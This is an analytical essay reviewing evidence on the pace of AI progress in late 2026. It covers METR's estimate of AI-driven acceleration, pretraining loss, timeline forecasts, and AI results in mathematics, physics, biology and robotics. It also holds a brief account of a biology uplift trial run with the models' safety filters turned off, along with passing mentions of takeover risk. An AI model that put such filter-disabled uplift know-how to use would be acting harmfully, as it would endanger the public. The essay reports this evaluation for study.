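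The main public evidence on the pace of AI progress is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other methods of analysis give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR includes models from all developers, the estimate drops to 1.4, possibly because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

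If training compute still grows 4.5-fold a year and scores rise with the logarithm of effective training compute, doubling the pace through better algorithms alone would require algorithmic efficiency to grow about 40-fold a year instead of threefold. The lower estimate, a 1.4-fold increase in pace, would require about 8.5-fold growth. Nobody has shown that index scores follow this relationship so closely, and part of the gain may come from later stages of training. Still, even the lower estimate would put algorithmic progress well above the rate that MacAskill and Moorhouse assumed.

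METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

The 80% estimate is hard for outsiders to judge because Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and, as METR discloses, removed most of the evidence that METR's staff found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR took no payment, and it disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic while the two organizations were in contact.

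In the running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist responded to METR's report with a different explanation. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company began training models to reason at length before answering. Anthropic's models showed a similar jump only in late 2025, perhaps because Anthropic benefited from this training later. Nobody credited AI research assistants with OpenAI's jump, because the assistants of 2024 weren't good enough.

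Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* supports part of this account, since progress on three of its four metrics sped up around the time reasoning models arrived. The lower estimate of 1.4 for all developers also fits, because a company that is catching up should speed up more than the industry. METR's staff had seen internal evidence that nostalgebraist had not, so their guess of 80% deserves some extra weight, but it is probably still less reliable than a measurement.

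### OpenAI's pretraining loss

In pretraining, a model learns to predict text, and its loss measures how poorly it predicts text it hasn't seen. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the losses OpenAI published for 13 models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. Log-perplexity, the form of loss OpenAI uses, fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast.

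Models aren't necessarily becoming useful seven times as fast, because pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage where models learn to solve science problems and write code, as Kaplan points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer and published the company's loss curve in response to OpenAI's.

Two broader capability indices show no break like OpenAI's. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a suggestion from METR's researchers that this may be because models differ in how well they use additional output. METR presents this as a hypothesis and has reviewed it less thoroughly than its full reports.

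A forum commenter, gw (2026), offers a more mundane explanation for the break in *gw's Shortform*. On this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and once it fixed its problems, it could apply a backlog of ideas and use computing power that it hadn't been able to exploit. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition together. If gw is right, the fall in loss should slow when the backlog runs out. It is too early to tell, because the OpenAI data cover less than a year since the break.

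### How much AI research AI now does

GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, whose authors include senior people at OpenAI and Anthropic, gives a more direct measure. Anthropic reported that AI systems completed 26% of its internal AI research and development work with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% five months earlier.

MacAskill and Moorhouse propose a trigger for action at the point where AI has automated half of machine-learning researchers' labour. Anthropic's 26% is a share of the work that gets done, including work that people would never have done by hand. The two percentages therefore have different denominators, and 26% does not mean that AI is halfway to the trigger. If AI runs a thousand extra experiments overnight, its share of the work goes up without saving any researcher time.

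The measure of lightly supervised work can also understate the labour saved. An assistant that halves the time every task takes saves half the labour, even if a person closely supervises all of it and the measure stays at zero. The trigger also concerns machine-learning researchers in general, while Anthropic's staff probably have better tools and more computing power than most. A fair test would need records of how long researchers take to do the same mix of work with and without AI.

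None of this measures parity across all of science. GovAI estimates that thousands of people do frontier AI research, while parity would mean matching about ten million researchers, many of whom work with cells, patients or telescopes. Faster AI research at one company could bring parity closer by producing better models, but Anthropic could automate all its research jobs before AI matched the world's biologists.

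### What the speed-up says about a feedback loop

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates two conclusions that people might draw from METR's findings. One is that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than expected. The other is that progress will then keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips. Davidson is much more confident in the first.

The loop can sustain itself only if better models supply more research labour, that labour speeds up research, and the research produces better models. The first step surprised Davidson most. Anthropic's models gained only about two years' worth of ordinary progress on the index, but the useful research labour they supplied rose far more than Davidson would have expected from that gain.

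The second link may still fail for lack of computing power to run experiments. Progress roughly doubled in speed without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the extreme view that extra labour hardly helps. But a doubling doesn't test the view Davidson takes more seriously, that a shortage of compute would cap progress at several times today's pace. It also doesn't show whether researchers could keep finding better algorithms without testing them at ever larger scale. METR saw no significant bottlenecks over the next twelve months, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of several possible bottlenecks.

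On the last link, Davidson reasons that if AI did not cause the speed-up, then ordinary research effort must be producing more progress than people thought, unless hiring or computing power for experiments also grew faster. A sceptic about the first link should therefore become more optimistic about the last. This seems only partly right. A self-sustaining loop needs the next several doublings of effort to be as productive, and if nostalgebraist is correct, Anthropic got a one-time gain from a new way of training, which is little evidence that they will be.

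Davidson concludes that the evidence favours accelerating progress but that "it could still go either way". Even without a self-sustaining loop, automating AI research would make progress much faster for a while.

### Forecasts of timing

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, reacted more strongly. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) use METR's estimates to calculate that AI has caused a 1.7-fold speed-up. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. By this they mean, roughly, AI so capable that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than lose the AI.

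Their simpler extrapolations give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028, and their main model, when restricted to match METR's estimate, gives a median of February 2027. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. These methods aren't very independent, since several start from METR's report or Anthropic's own figures. If the true speed-up is 1.4 or mostly a late benefit from reasoning training, most of the dates should shift later together.

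In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, which Todd cites, the median respondent thought AI would not solve a famous open problem in mathematics until about 2054, but AI solved one in September 2026.

Other groups also underestimated the pace of AI progress. Todd, who argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility, finds that superforecasters and the public most underestimated progress over the following 18 months, and that AI experts did so less. Most forecasters expected an 80% time horizon of three hours by the end of 2026, but models reached it in April. Todd also predicted that AI would score only 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it scored 94% by September.

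Company leaders were only a little too optimistic. What they predicted within six months tended to take six to 18 months. Events also moved 70–90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, which makes that scenario one of the more accurate forecasts and gives some reason to pay attention to its authors now. But most of the forecasting errors Todd counts concern test scores and revenue. Most forecasters, including Todd, also expected no large effect on GDP or employment by this point, and they were right.

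## Effects so far in science, industry and society

Progress is already uneven, as MacAskill and Moorhouse predicted it would be in the years after parity, although AI has not yet reached parity across science. The best-known problems in mathematics are being solved dozens of times faster than before, while the US Food and Drug Administration has not fully approved any drug discovered by AI.

### Mathematics

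Binder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often they appear in the titles and abstracts of papers in zbMATH Open, the main index of the mathematical literature. Of the 100 most-mentioned problems, 32 were solved in the six months to December 2026, more than in the 34 years from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four. The average over those 34 years was less than one a year, so the pace rose more than 60-fold.

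| Rank by mentions | Resolved 1975–2025 | Resolved since May 2026 | Speed-up per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 5 | 5 | 96x |
| 11–30 | 10 | 4 | 39x |
| 31–100 | 39 | 23 | 57x |
| 101–300 | 123 | 63 | 47x |

The speed-up is large at every rank, so it doesn't depend on the cutoff Binder chose. AI is also doing more than finding counterexamples, which make up about a fifth of its results in the top 300, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

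Some of the pace may come from clearing a one-time backlog. Once models were good enough for research mathematics, they could solve every problem just below that level, including some that had been open for decades, and the remaining problems are presumably harder. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 open problems and on 6 October published results on 372 of them. The model fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%. More than nine in ten of the original problems remained unsolved, though better models may well solve many of them.

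Leech and colleagues estimate that each of these results cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 in computing. Binder found an average of $110 for nine problems with usable data, not counting outliers such as the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow, which cost $2.7 million. A person would probably need at least as long to produce one of these results as to produce an ordinary paper, which Binder estimates takes a little over four months of full-time research.

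These results are hard to convert into an amount of AI research effort. Suppose each of the 372 would have taken one person seven years, as Fermat's last theorem took Andrew Wiles. Together they would amount to about 2,600 years of work, which the world's ten million researchers do in a little over two hours. But most of those researchers could not have proved any of these theorems however long they had, so the results must be worth more than two hours of their work. Anyone who wants to date parity by counting equivalent researchers first has to decide how much more the results are worth.

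### Theoretical physics

Theoretical physicists don't need laboratories, so their field should be moving almost as fast as mathematics. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave five AI agents 50 unpublished problems on subjects from fluid flow to black holes. A world expert could solve a typical one in a day or less. One problem was to redo a published five-dimensional black-hole calculation in four dimensions. One of the original paper's authors needed about a day, and other experts would have needed several.

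OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50, at an average cost of about $2.30. Without access to the web, it solved 46. The physicists at first marked several more of its answers wrong, but then found the mistakes in their own solutions.

Even so, AI agents have not made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics. Chandra and colleagues call their problems "turn-the-crank" research, meaning that a physicist could solve them by extending a known result with known techniques. Before doing such a calculation, somebody has to propose a theory, find a question worth asking about it, and turn the question into something they can calculate. Chandra and colleagues also have the impression, which they say they can't quantify, that agents dwell on details people think are dull and are bad at switching to an easier but equally interesting problem when the first one proves too hard.

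The contrast with mathematics suggests that a field won't necessarily speed up just because it needs no experiments. Mathematicians had already stated thousands of open problems precisely, and they can check a proof once they have it. Physicists have fewer precisely stated questions. If AI is much better at answering such questions than at finding them, it could solve all the famous problems and still not reach parity under the stricter of the paper's two definitions.

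### Laboratories and drug trials

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran something close to a test of how well people can do experiments under AI direction. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that model how to make a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the leading language models of mid-2025.

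Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%). AI seemed to help more with the earlier stages. In the cell-culture task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. But the models often recommended the wrong genetic sequences and reagents for the cloning task. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource.

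So few people finished that the trial could not detect a moderate benefit. Hong and colleagues estimate that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. The models tested are also more than a year old, and trained technicians might use them better. The result is weak evidence about AI in late 2026, but it shows that models can beat experts on biology tests and still give a beginner little help in the lab.

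Drug development is slow because of human trials. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, the first phase takes several months, the second up to two years and the third between one and four years. A drug that entered trials at the start of 2026 would therefore finish them between late 2027 and 2032, no matter how good the AI that designed it. The lack of approvals so far is mostly due to how recently AI began designing drugs.

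If AI designs better molecules, more drugs should pass the early phases of clinical trials years before the trials themselves get shorter. About 70% of drugs now pass the first phase, 33% of those pass the second, and 25–30% of those pass the third, so only 6–7% pass all three. Too few AI-designed drugs have been through trials to judge yet whether AI improves these rates, and some have already failed.

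The US regulator should decide on the leading candidate, zasocitinib, in early 2027. An approval would be only partial evidence that AI is useful in drug discovery, because the company that discovered the drug used physics-based simulation as well as machine learning.

### The objection about benchmarks

The critic who questioned the paper's growth figures in 2025 also objected to its evidence that AI was approaching human researchers, which came largely from benchmarks such as multiple-choice science questions and coding tasks. The critic argued that models could do well on these by memorising answers and relying on superficial patterns. On a set of new mathematics problems, one model had scored 25% and all the others under 5%. The critic knew of no case where a language model had significantly sped up any part of science.

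The author who replied agreed that benchmark scores don't necessarily carry over to real work, and thought this was one of the main questions dividing people over how quickly AI would transform the world.

The critic's claim about science no longer holds, because models have found new proofs, which they could not have memorised. They do seem to have memorised much of the physics literature, since their scores barely fell without web access, but the answers to Chandra and colleagues' problems weren't in that literature.

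The warning against inferring real-world usefulness from test scores has held up better, at least in biology. The critic also expected AI's practical effects to take decades, and cited a large Danish survey that found AI had changed earnings and hours by less than 1% in the most exposed occupations. It is too early to judge that forecast.

### Why theorems don't raise productivity much

Todd found that AI has had no large effect on GDP or employment so far. This is compatible with the burst of mathematical results, because a theorem raises total factor productivity only when someone puts it to productive use.

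Aaronson (2026), a theoretical computer scientist, writes in *The Mathocalypse* that he knows of no direct practical use for any of OpenAI's October results, several of which are in his field. One proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems even slightly beating a standard approximation method is intractable in general. This is a major discovery, but its most immediate practical consequence is that programmers can stop looking for a better method.

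Another result breaks a speed barrier that had stood since the 1960s for the Fourier transform, a calculation used throughout signal processing. The old method takes a number of steps proportional to n log n, where n is the size of the input. The new one replaces log n with log n raised to a power just below 1, roughly 0.9999999999999. For an input of a billion points, that saves about one step in a trillion, if the two methods are otherwise equally efficient.

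Aaronson expects some of the new ideas to become useful once people, or AI, understand them well enough to apply them elsewhere. The productivity gains would have to come from those applications. Suppose mathematics used 1% of the world's labour and capital, which is surely too high, and AI could do all of that work without using any of either. The economy could put that 1% to other uses, and TFP would rise once, by about 1%. That is less than an ordinary year's growth, while a century of progress in a decade requires TFP to multiply by about 3.5.

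MacAskill and Moorhouse give an older example of a narrow field speeding up. They estimate that experimental methods would have taken 80 years to match one year's output from AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. But a predicted structure doesn't show everything about how a protein behaves, and drugs designed from one still need human trials.

The forecast could therefore look right by one of the paper's standards and wrong by another. MacAskill and Moorhouse define technological progress broadly enough to include pure mathematics and philosophy, but they use a model of total factor productivity (TFP) to calculate what counts as a century's worth of progress. Mathematics has already sped up sharply under the broad definition. Binder counts over 25 years' worth of ordinary progress on the top 300 problems in about six months, but the resulting theorems have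 added almost nothing to TFP.

TFP seems the better standard for the central forecast, because it doesn't require anyone to compare the value of different kinds of discovery, such as theorems and vaccines. It could still miss real progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that economic statistics become ambiguous when AI introduces many new kinds of product, and they consider physical growth easier to measure.

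### Robots

Physical growth is also the measure of whether an industrial explosion is happening. In early 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated that perhaps 10,000 humanoid robots were being made a year and that the best ones cost about $100,000. They reasoned that a robot able to replace a worker paid $50,000 a year could work five times the hours, and so bring in $250,000 a year. After $25,000 a year for electricity, repairs and other costs, it would pay for itself in under six months.

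MacAskill and Moorhouse expect robot prices to fall as production grows. If each doubling of cumulative production cut the cost by 20%, as happened with solar panels, the price would have dropped 97.5%, to about $2,500, by the time factories were making a billion robots a year. Going from 10,000 a year to a billion takes almost 17 doublings, so if production doubled every year from 2025, it would reach a billion a year in about 2042.

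That is slow for an explosion, but early growth could mislead in either direction. Production can double several times from such a small base without affecting the wider economy, and it could also speed up suddenly once robots become good enough. How quickly buyers recover the price of a robot is therefore more informative than how many robots are sold. If employers began to recover that price within months by using general-purpose robots for ordinary jobs, they would have reason to buy as many as factories could make.

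### Early evidence on the grand challenges

In mathematics, AI progress is already outpacing people's ability to follow it, a small example of the worry behind most of the grand challenges. When OpenAI released its 372 results in one day, almost nobody understood any of the proofs. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had spent years trying to prove the Unique Games Conjecture. She could not read the paper without help from AI, and called its central construction "alien craziness".

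People can trust many of these proofs without understanding them. Leech and colleagues report that 42% of the results come with a complete version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Proofs that people can't follow but a computer can check are a much milder problem than the persuasive falsehoods that MacAskill and Moorhouse fear. The longer-term risk is that fewer people learn enough to judge what AI produces. Chandra and colleagues say that some of their problems would have made good first projects for young physicists until recently, but that supervisors should no longer assign them as original research.

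Mathematicians have also argued about whether to restrain the use of AI in their field. The Association for Human Mathematics condemned OpenAI's release, partly because mathematicians had not asked for the work. Aaronson called it untenable to object to people solving open problems with AI, since anyone is free to try them and soon anyone with a subscription will be able to solve them this way. MacAskill had suggested that many small restrictions might together slow AI progress. Mathematics is an unpromising place to start, because the people who lose out are mostly mathematicians and a ban would be nearly impossible to enforce. Aaronson does want academics to press AI companies on the overall pace of development.

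The physics test provides a hint about concentration of power. GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 solved 49 and 46 of the problems, while the two open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, solved 27 and 21. Companies also have stronger models in-house, and an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models proved the Riemann hypothesis in November. MacAskill and Moorhouse want many parties to keep access to frontier AI. For now, a physics calculation from one of the best public models costs a few dollars, so the gap matters less for everyday research than for making the next big discovery. None of this is close to the control over armies and governments that worries MacAskill and Moorhouse most.

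Among destructive technologies, Hong and colleagues' trial is relevant only to engineered pathogens. The researchers turned off the models' safety filters, and novices using them still did no better at completing the core tasks. This is mildly reassuring about beginners using the AI of 2025, but much less so about trained biologists or newer models.

The other three destructive technologies on MacAskill and Moorhouse's list are drone swarms, larger nuclear arsenals and atomically precise manufacturing, which builds objects molecule by molecule. Cyberattacks have no entry of their own and come up mainly as a way for an enemy to seize control of an automated army. This omission is odd because hacking needs no laboratory or factory, and an attacker can often tell at once whether an attempt has worked. If AI speeds up that kind of work first, as the paper argues, cyberattacks should be among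 the earliest dangers to grow.

The prediction of major new space agreements by around 2027 still has about a year to run. It is too early to judge the warnings about AI takeover, permanent value lock-in and the treatment of digital minds, since they mostly concern systems more capable than today's. It is also too early to judge the claims about abundance, which depends on productivity growth that has not yet appeared.
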